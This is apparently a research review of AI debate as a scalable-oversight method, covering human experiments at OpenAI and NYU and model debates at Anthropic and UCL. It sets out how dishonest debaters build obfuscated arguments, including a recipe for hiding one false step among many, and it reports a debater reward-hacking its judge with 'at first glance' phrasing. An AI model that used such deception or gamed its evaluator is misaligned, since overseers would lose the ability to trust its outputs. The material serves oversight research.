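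Simply picking a winner can favour a liar who overstates a claim's probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. The liar's figure looks better whenever the claim is true, which is 98 times in 100. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by how much the outcome favours one probability over the other. With a logarithmic score, the liar gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, each time the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, each time it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09 per claim.

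In an interview with AXRP (2021), Barnes said that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with. In one ice debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest debater could use either meaning, depending on which half of the argument the honest debater attacked. With only 250 characters for each argument, the honest debater struggled to explain the trick.

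Under the new rule, a program saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which half of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks the half that fails under that meaning; otherwise, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

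Cross-examination relies on saved copies of a debater, which are impossible with people, so the team devised substitutes. Debaters could rewind the debate when an answer surprised their opponent, or a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer in their place. In theory, cross-examination extends what a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. The team also thought it might make training difficult, because it gives each debater a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies, even though all of them are copies of one model, and this game might have no equilibrium.

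### The obfuscated argument

Barnes ran into the problem that stopped the cycle while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, the water would travel equally far from each, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

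A year later, Barnes and Christiano described the general case. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps among many good ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are.

Suppose the dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow, and both debaters consider each step 99% likely to hold. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument probably fails, yet any single step the judge examines almost certainly holds.

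Being certain, for some other reason, that the conclusion is false hardly helps the honest debater. At least one step must then be wrong, but this raises the chance that any particular step is wrong only from 1% to about 1.6%. If exactly one step is wrong and the honest debater has to guess where to look, they will find the flaw one time in a hundred. In the 2018 prime-counting example, the critic always knew which half of the range contained the error, so each round brought the debate closer to it. Here the honest debater has to guess in each round, and a wrong guess moves the debate into a part of the argument that is sound.

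Suppose instead that the honest debater has a correct argument of 100 steps, and the liar replies that it must contain a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge sees much the same debate as before, in which one debater trusts a long argument, the other doubts it, and whichever step they examine turns out to be fine. Accepting any argument without a visible flaw will reward liars, but rejecting long arguments will punish honest debaters who have no short one. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell the two situations apart.

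They also gave a recipe for making such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and need not have much to do with F. The liar then makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of them is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, because F is false. A liar who doesn't know whether A is true doesn't know which claim is false either. The liar can then defend each claim in the same way, using new statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and each is about 99.9% likely to be true.

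The liar benefits from not knowing where the flaw in its argument is. The two debaters are copies of the same model, so if the liar knew, the honest debater would know too. Cross-examination doesn't help, because it catches debaters who change their story. A liar that doesn't know where the flaw is can commit to every step at the start and never contradict itself.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments didn't look different enough to be reassuring. In two examples they wrote out, less than half of the argument took about 30 claims, and judges would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favour the honest side.

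### A limit in principle

Even a system far more capable than any person could fail as the people in the experiment did. More skilful debaters would find more of the flaws, but a more skilful liar can also build longer and subtler arguments, and finding a flaw can be vastly harder than hiding one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The liar says the number has no prime factors, picks a suitable number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, using a test that doesn't reveal them, but can't say which of the two claims is wrong. A debater who could reliably identify the wrong claim for any X could find the factors, and so break a code that much of the internet relies on.

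They didn't expect this trick to fool anyone, because an honest debater could explain that checking the test is much easier than finding the factors. They saw no equally clear giveaway in the physics arguments.

The theory leads to the same conclusion. The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters that can find any flaw, however much computing it takes. For debaters with realistic computing power, Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which contains problems whose proofs are short enough for a prover to write out in full and for a judge with access to random numbers to check. Debate then adds little, because developers could have both debaters write out their whole proofs and have a model check every line. When a reader suggested letting the debaters write full arguments in advance and quote each other's, one of the two researchers replied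 that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

This matters because, as Barnes and Christiano see it, the things experts know often don't have short proofs. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years of solving problems. To persuade a layperson, she has to justify that confidence in many small steps that don't resemble her own thinking. She can judge by instinct whether the conclusion is right, but she may not be able to find the small step that has failed. A model that has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data could easily be in the same position.

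The argument that obfuscation is possible is stronger than the evidence that it is common. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had done, and that the team had not firmly established that the strategy works. They had written a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could get good at producing them. She said she might notice that an argument about mechanics looked fishy, but would have no idea with one about quantum physics.

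Barnes later became more open to the possibility that obfuscated arguments are rarer than she had feared. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed one way to deal with them, and Barnes wrote in the comments that it didn't solve her original examples. But she added that her recipe might not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that one bad step would not invalidate the whole case. Irving replied that scalable oversight experiments since then had been too weak to detect the problem at all. Barnes thought future ones should use well-trained judges and demand very reliable verdicts. A study that only looks for a significant improvement over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

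In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described a quick cycle in which Barnes found and fixed flaws until "they found this flaw and they stuck on that one." He also said that experiments with people revealed the problem. Barnes and Christiano gave a slightly different account in 2020, writing that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier and that the new discovery was how often a dishonest debater could create it in ordinary language. In 2026 Irving still knew of no good solution, and he expected the problem to affect any method in which AI systems help supervise stronger ones.

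### After the human experiments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that experiments with people were no longer the best way forward. If debate can't verify knowledge that comes from patterns in data, developers need another basis for trusting what a model has learned, and Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be better suited to finding one. By April 2021, Barnes was no longer working on debate and Christiano was setting up his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Barnes later founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Their departures probably also helped to end debate research at OpenAI, though they gave only the scientific reason.

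Irving had moved to DeepMind. In 2022 he told AXRP that he was still building towards debate but had not yet put together a system that could hold long, multi-round debates. One piece of that work was GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. A debate has to end in facts that a judge can check, and quotations provide many more of them.

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) kept the first step of debate, in which a model points out a flaw, and left out the opponent's reply. The team included Ouyang, who had worked on the debate experiments, and William Saunders, who had built the software for the later ones. They trained models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But larger models did not clearly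 get better at explaining flaws relative to detecting them, which suggests that models often had some indication that a summary was bad but did not explain why. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has a more extreme version of this difficulty.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved on to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, arguing that debate research had relied too heavily on questions about short science-fiction stories and that methods now had to work on realistic tasks. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then used human ratings of critiques to train CriticGPT. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often. During training, CriticGPT had no opponent to answer its critiques,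 so the result supports AI-assisted checking more than it supports debate.

Also in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI returned to adversarial training in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, sometimes correctly in a way that a smaller checking model would accept and sometimes wrongly in a way that would fool it, and they trained the checker to tell the difference. The correct solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time. However, the reward depended on known right answers, which are missing in the cases that debate is meant for.

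Debates with human judges continued outside OpenAI. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* is a talk about Anthropic's plans for debates between AI systems with a human moderator. Its sources include the 2018 proposal and later work by Irving, Askell and Barnes.

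## New York University, 2022–2023: reading-comprehension tests with human judges

Researchers at New York University (NYU) already had thousands of questions that they could adapt for debates, whereas Barnes's team at OpenAI had to find suitable physics puzzles one at a time. Pang, Parrish and colleagues had published 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories, in *QuALITY* (2021) to test whether language models could understand a whole document.

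A typical story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The question writers read each text in full, and two groups of people then tried their questions. One group had unlimited time, and the other had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search it for a keyword. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong formed a hard subset, about half of the total. A further panel with unlimited time scored 93.5% on a sample of all the questions and 89.1% on the hard ones.

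Reading-comprehension tests suited debate experiments because researchers knew the answers and could decide who was an expert by choosing who read the story. General knowledge hardly helps those who haven't read it, because the stories are fiction.

### Sandwiching

This arrangement is a simple case of "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) as a way to practise supervising capable systems before mistakes become dangerous. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reach the more capable group's judgements. In her example, people without medical training try to get good medical advice from GPT-3, a language model trained on a great deal of both medical research and nonsense. They may not ask a doctor or look anything up,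 and doctors mark the results at the end. If a method repeatedly passes such tests, there is some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can mark.

Cotra accepted that such practice might not help with a system that behaves well during training and later acts against its users. One reader suggested that an easy way to produce the less capable group was to give people who could do the task too little time or withhold some of the facts from them. The QuALITY experiments all use one of these shortcuts.

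Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, without debate. They gave people five minutes with a QuALITY story and its question. Working alone, participants chose the right answer from four options 49% of the time. The best result from the model alone was 67%. Participants who could chat with the model reached 77%, and a confidence-weighted vote among four of them reached 86%. A second test, on exam questions in specialised subjects, showed a similar pattern.

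On QuALITY, participants seem to have benefited mostly from using the model to find passages, which they then checked in the story. They still made confident mistakes. When the group vote was at the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right only 88% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants, who read fast enough to score 89% unaided and so didn't count as a non-expert. The model wasn't trying to mislead anyone in these tests. Bowman and colleagues thought debate would be a harder and more realistic test, because a debater on the wrong side has to mislead the judge even if the model is normally helpful.

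### Written arguments for both sides

Earlier in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested debates in which each side makes one statement and neither replies (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). They hoped to use the arguments to train models to argue for either of two answers and cite evidence, but first they wanted to know whether such arguments help people.

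The researchers hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one. The bonus for wrong answers was larger because they are harder to defend.

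The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk and had 90 seconds per question, during which they could always search the whole story. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations added. Adding the arguments as well did not improve accuracy further, with judges right 71.7% of the time.

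In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after being misled. Judges also leaned slightly towards the answer with the longer argument or more quotations. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was partly to blame, because neither writer responded to the other, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the wrong argument. They also disliked the artificial time limit, but limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds had made almost no difference in a pilot. Sam Bowman, who worked on all the NYU studies, wrote in an online comment that single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge. He expected debates with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence them.

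In the next study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added one reply by hiring new writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot, and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges could now abstain, and the payments made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure at first, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. The table gives the percentages after judges had seen the second round of material.

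| What judges saw besides the story | Abstain below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Quotations | 75% | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Quotations and arguments | 75% | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either payment scheme. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. In a sample rated by the researchers, average scores were above 7 out of 10, and 85–90% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they attacked.

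Parrish and colleagues thought the questions were a more likely cause. Some ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers can be partly right. With factual questions, a judge who can search the story may not need the arguments. In one debate, the wrong answer is that an alien ship is delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The debater defending this answer argues that the ship's "masters" want the passengers unharmed, as bounty hunters would. The rebuttal is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge can discover in a few seconds by searching.

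### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once for their 2023 study. The judge could no longer open the story and saw only what the debaters quoted. The judge could also ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they wanted.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so the dishonest debater couldn't build a story around the honest one's case. They then took turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were exact. After each round, the judge commented and gave a probability for each answer. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice the space, which kept the amount of text per round the same as in debate.

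Pilot debates without a judge's comments had often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case looked to someone who hadn't read the story. Michael and colleagues therefore let the judge decide when to stop, and scored the judge by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% immediately scores −1. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6. The small charge for each round discourages judges from asking for quotations until they have seen most of the story.

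Nineteen people acted as both debaters and judges: twelve members of NYU's debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some, GPT-4 played the debaters or the consultant, but the judge was always a person.

| Who argued, and how | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
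|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and the debates used about two-thirds as much text. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. Confident mistakes lowered judges' scores so much that, in every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and ending the session there.

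Michael and colleagues picked out one pair of transcripts to illustrate what a second debater can add. Both concern a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide why. In the debate, the dishonest debater says Pashkov wants them to make trouble for the Americans, and quotes him saying that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge gives this answer a 70% probability. The honest debater replies that the conversation comes early in the story, and that Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, later leaves it in a stolen car so that they get the blame for his own operation. The judge ends up 99% sure that he was using them as scapegoats. In the consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer using the same conversation, no opponent brings up the invoice, and the judge gets the question wrong.

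The ten-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy only in June, when the participants had already practised debate for months. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is quite uncertain.

### Calibration and the remaining errors

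A judge is well calibrated if, for example, the answers they call 80% likely are right 80% of the time. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and it was smallest in human debate. Calibration matters when a debate is too confusing to settle, because a calibrated judge can at least report being unsure. But judges in all four conditions were overconfident when their stated confidence was above 90%. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

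Michael and colleagues also reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded why, often giving more than one reason. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 33%, the judge had stopped before anyone could respond, either after a single round or straight after switching sides. A rule requiring one more round would prevent this last error. In consultancy, the most common failure was that a dishonest consultant kept the key evidence from the judge (52%).

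Michael and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign for debate, because more capable debaters should miss less evidence, while more capable consultants should be better at hiding it. However, the percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format. A stronger pair of debaters would also include a stronger liar, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their liars may have overlooked winning strategies or given up too easily. This is hard to check from a transcript, because someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether it would have worked.

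The NYU researchers didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. This is weak reassurance about the physics debates, where long chains of reasoning caused the problem. The human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and a few quoted facts were usually enough to settle the question.

### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much worse at engaging with its opponent's points.

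GPT-4 consultants were less successful at deceiving judges than human consultants were. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, while dishonest human consultants misled the judge in 40% of their sessions. Participants learned to ask GPT-4 about the other answer, or for a summary of the whole story, because its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer.

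Michael and colleagues treated the move from GPT-4 to human debaters as an increase in skill. Judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. One would want this pattern from a method meant for increasingly capable systems, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 also differs from student debaters in more than skill. Its developers trained it to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues grant that this training may partly explain why it lies poorly. Comparing GPT-4 with people can suggest a trend, but testing it would take debaters of the same kind at several levels of skill.

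### Hidden information and superior ability

One objection to the design is that the judges were no less able than the debaters. They came from the same group and swapped roles between sessions. A judge who saw the invoice passage could understand it, but might not understand a line of an advanced proof.

Michael and colleagues defend the design by noting that judges depended on the debaters. Before 91% of the debates, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The full evidence was too long to quote, as it would be for many real questions, and hiding it put judges in a position similar to that of someone judging systems that know far more than they do. They nevertheless list this "limited notion of expertise gap" among their limitations, and say it is unclear whether the result extends to gaps in reasoning or persuasion. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael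 called long-text reading comprehension a proxy, used because repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to devise.

The objection is stronger because consultancy typically failed through concealment. The consultant could leave out facts because the judge could not see the text, whereas an opponent with the same text could reveal them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second debater brings out facts the first would rather omit, but much weaker evidence about disputes where the judge has all the facts and the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Michael and colleagues also share Barnes and Christiano's worry about expert intuition, which a debater cannot prove by quoting a passage.

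Experiments can get closer to a gap in ability by using harder questions or stronger debaters. Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes GPQA, a set of harder questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. The questions are hard for scientists from other fields even with tens of minutes and access to Google, partly because they draw on know-how that people rarely write down. Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters in their 2026 experiments. They hid nothing and gave non-experts debates by a model that outperforms their model judges on standard tests. They argue that this captures a broader difference, including persuasiveness, though they call it a limited measure too.

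### Short arguments and longer debates

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their 2023 result seems to contradict the two from 2022. Their debaters always had to expect another round, so lying was risky even when no further round took place. Their judges could also ask questions. The judges in 2022 could search the story, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments.

Length alone is not a very convincing explanation, because the human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds. NYU's later training study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also found that judges did equally well on one-turn and two-turn debates, although its debaters and judges were models. Hiding the story from the judges probably matters more. That would also fit Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people who could open the story gained a lot from help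 finding the right passage.

The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone, while Michael and colleagues compared two advisers with one. All three results could be true if most of the benefit comes from seeing evidence chosen by both sides. The amount of evidence can't explain the benefit, since human consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. But Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw both debaters' quotations without the arguments, so their study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a balanced selection of quotations.

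The null results therefore provide little evidence about long debates over material that the judge can't inspect. They do count against the more modest hope that a reviewer who, like many real reviewers, can open the document and already has the relevant passages will judge better after reading a case for each side.

### Why the next debaters were models

Michael and colleagues wanted debate to become a training step alongside RLHF or in place of it. They gave two practical reasons for using models as debaters. Their study had taken almost a year from first pilots to final results, and new rules would be much quicker to test on models. Training models to win could also uncover dishonest strategies that human debaters might miss.

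Bowman also said in his talk that reaching the 84% had taken many months of work, so it might be hard to raise accuracy on QuALITY much further with human debaters.

Like Irving and colleagues in 2018, Michael and colleagues planned to have a model of human judges decide most of the training debates. The plan still relied heavily on people, who would keep checking that model as the subjects changed and the debaters improved. Michael and colleagues warned against using only models already trained to be honest, because these might never find the best lies, and the honest side would then never learn to answer them. They also warned that a judge model's training data might include the stories, in which case the model could answer from memory rather than from the debate.

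GPQA would have been a better test of ability, but Bowman thought full demonstrations on it would have to wait for better language models. Anthropic's first experiments with model debaters used QuALITY, as did those of Khan and colleagues.

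## Anthropic and University College London, 2023–2024: language models debate before human judges

In early 2023, Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted a debate agenda for Anthropic and NYU that proposed training two copies of a model to argue for opposite answers to a two-choice question. Reinforcement learning would reward each copy according to the judge's confidence in its answer. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman explained that if the judge ended up 75% sure of answer A, the debater defending A would get a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. The judge would also train by practising on questions with known answers and learning which of its verdicts were wrong. However, the best-known results from this group of researchers come from experiments that did not update the debaters' weights.

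The plan also differed from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which a debate would narrow to a single point that the judge could check. Bowman and Lanham wanted the judge to evaluate the entire argument, and they imposed no structure on the debate, expecting good norms to develop as the judge learned what to trust. They thought this would be less brittle, but it would make some questions extremely laborious to settle and others perhaps impossible. Bowman's example was an answer that can be proved only by working through an exponential number of cases.

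The judge could also decline to decide. The plan included this option so that a debater could not win with an obfuscated argument, a long case that the judge can't verify, even if the opponent found no flaw in it. An honest debater with such a case would not win either, but Bowman cared more about correct verdicts than about getting one for every question.

After the talk, an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters held the same wrong belief, so that neither raised the decisive objection. Bowman replied that the judge has to verify the evidence and the logic, and can't just side with whoever argued better. Another audience member worried that the debaters would learn to exploit blind spots in human reasoning. Bowman hoped that careful judges could learn to avoid any fallacy that people kept pointing out to them, and he planned to rely on a small, heavily trained group. If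 some blind spots survive that training, he said, "then none of this works." He said it was also an open question whether judges trained on questions with checkable answers could handle much stranger ones.

### A cheap test before training

Ansh Radhakrishnan reported the first experiments in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. He wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. He therefore had each debater write one opening statement without seeing the other's, and try to answer the most obvious objections in advance. The questions came from QuALITY. Each had two possible answers, and the judge could not see the story. A program marked which quotations from the story were genuine.

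Reinforcement learning is slow and expensive, so he began with best-of-N, in which a debater writes several arguments and a selector picks one. If each argument has a 30% chance of winning and the debater writes eight, the chance that all eight would lose is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A selector that reliably picks a winning argument whenever there is one would therefore raise the debater's win rate from 30% to about 94%.

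| Arguments written | Chance that at least one would win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 16 | 99.7% |

Real gains are smaller, because the attempts are rarely independent. If a debater has a 30% win rate because it wins easily on three questions in ten and has no good argument on the other seven, writing more arguments doesn't raise that rate. The selector may also misjudge which argument will win. In Anthropic's tests, the selector was the judge model, which compared each argument with a placeholder that merely asserted the other answer. An argument that beats a placeholder may still lose to a real opponent, especially one that has also chosen its best attempt.

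Debaters' win rates rose with N. When a reader suggested that this result was mainly a sanity check, since the same judge picked both the argument and the winner, Radhakrishnan largely agreed.

### Training Claude 2 to debate

He then trained a debater model by self-play on 1,586 questions and kept another 500 for testing. At first, the reward also included a score from a model of human preferences, but this turned out to be unnecessary. In further runs, he trained the judge at the same time by showing it the right answers.

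To measure the debaters, he used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

chance that player 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are the ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both raised the debaters' ratings, and the improvements stacked. Bowman put the gain from optimisation at about 100 points.

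The judge improved as well. The table compares it with a "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but saw no arguments.

| Training steps | Judge that reads both arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

A judge could evidently answer two-thirds of the questions correctly without reading anything, so the arguments added about six percentage points at the start and eleven at the end. Each figure averages over the same pool of weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise reflects improvement in the judge more than in the debaters. Radhakrishnan also looked for a link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy but found no strong effect, which he thought was probably due to the limits of current models.

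The runs also produced an early case of reward hacking. Before the judge was trained in parallel, the debater learned to introduce wrong answers by claiming that the other answer might seem correct "at first glance" but that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured this wording. Training the judge alongside the debater removed the problem, but doing so requires questions with known answers.

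Radhakrishnan considered the results promising "in a simple and constrained setting". He used only one dataset, and he based his view that the arguments were getting better on reading roughly 30 debates. The judge's accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other. He thought the biggest need was more tasks. As a harder test, he suggested training the debaters and judge on several tasks, freezing the judge, then training the debaters on a new task to see whether the judge still found the right answers. He also wanted experiments with human judges, and trials that assumed the models were scheming against their overseers.

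### Prompted models and a hidden story

Akbir Khan at University College London led the project that brought in human judges, with Radhakrishnan and Bowman among his co-authors. Khan and colleagues started with questions where no information was hidden from the judge. GPT-4 debated before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard benchmarks. On nine of them, the judge did worse than a model answering without a debate. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively.

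These failures, reported in an appendix, affect how far the main result extends. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, while a weak judge can't weigh the arguments properly. They moved to QuALITY because hiding the story from the judge forces it to depend on the debaters.

Debaters also conceded less often on QuALITY, because its long stories supply plausible evidence for wrong answers. On many other datasets, a model assigned the wrong answer would concede, probably because its developers had trained it to be honest. When a debater concedes, the judge looks very accurate, though the debate has tested nothing. Khan and colleagues also gave both debaters nearly identical instructions, without telling either which answer was right, and tuned those instructions to raise win rates instead of judge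 accuracy.

Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the debaters wrote at the same time, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants had up to 300 words, so the judge read about as much in either format. The word limits were necessary because model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Model judges also tended to favour answers based on their position, so each one judged every debate twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

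### Does persuasiveness favour the truth?

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-N, with GPT-4-Turbo choosing among the samples. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which another model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. The debaters then competed in a tournament on 291 questions, and each pair swapped sides so that neither gained from having the easier answer.

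The choice of language model affected Elo ratings most. Across judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 averaged 141 Elo points above plain Claude 2.1, while GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 was 60 points below it. Best-of-N helped more than critique-and-refinement, though for GPT-4-Turbo the benefit levelled off after 16 attempts.

Khan and colleagues also calculated separate ratings for arguing the right and the wrong answer. Models were more persuasive when defending the right one, and the gap was wider for the stronger debaters. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. This held for three model judges, including two that had not been used to select arguments.

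In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants led judges to worse verdicts. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so optimisation had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

| Who judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

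The model judge's 54% accuracy makes consultancy look worse than it is. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that this judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees with a consultant who is wrong half the time will score 50%, so the low figure mostly reflects the judge's tendency to agree. The human judges' figures give a fairer comparison. Michael's group later trained a better-calibrated judge, and it too became more accurate as debaters grew stronger.

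The NYU experiments with human debaters could not separate the value of the arguments from the value of the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested them separately by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, so once it had both sides' quotations, the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find that format more natural. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse as the debate continued.

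### The human judges

The researchers recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a service that supplies paid annotators, and kept 21. They selected judges by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, because selecting by accuracy would require known answers. After five weeks of pilots, the judges spent four weeks on 47 test questions. They gave 953 verdicts in the test and 6,476 over the whole project, which took more than a thousand hours of their time.

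Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In half of the conditions, judges could question the models during the exchange, and in the other half they read a finished transcript. Debate beat consultancy in both cases, clearly with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but only just when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear.

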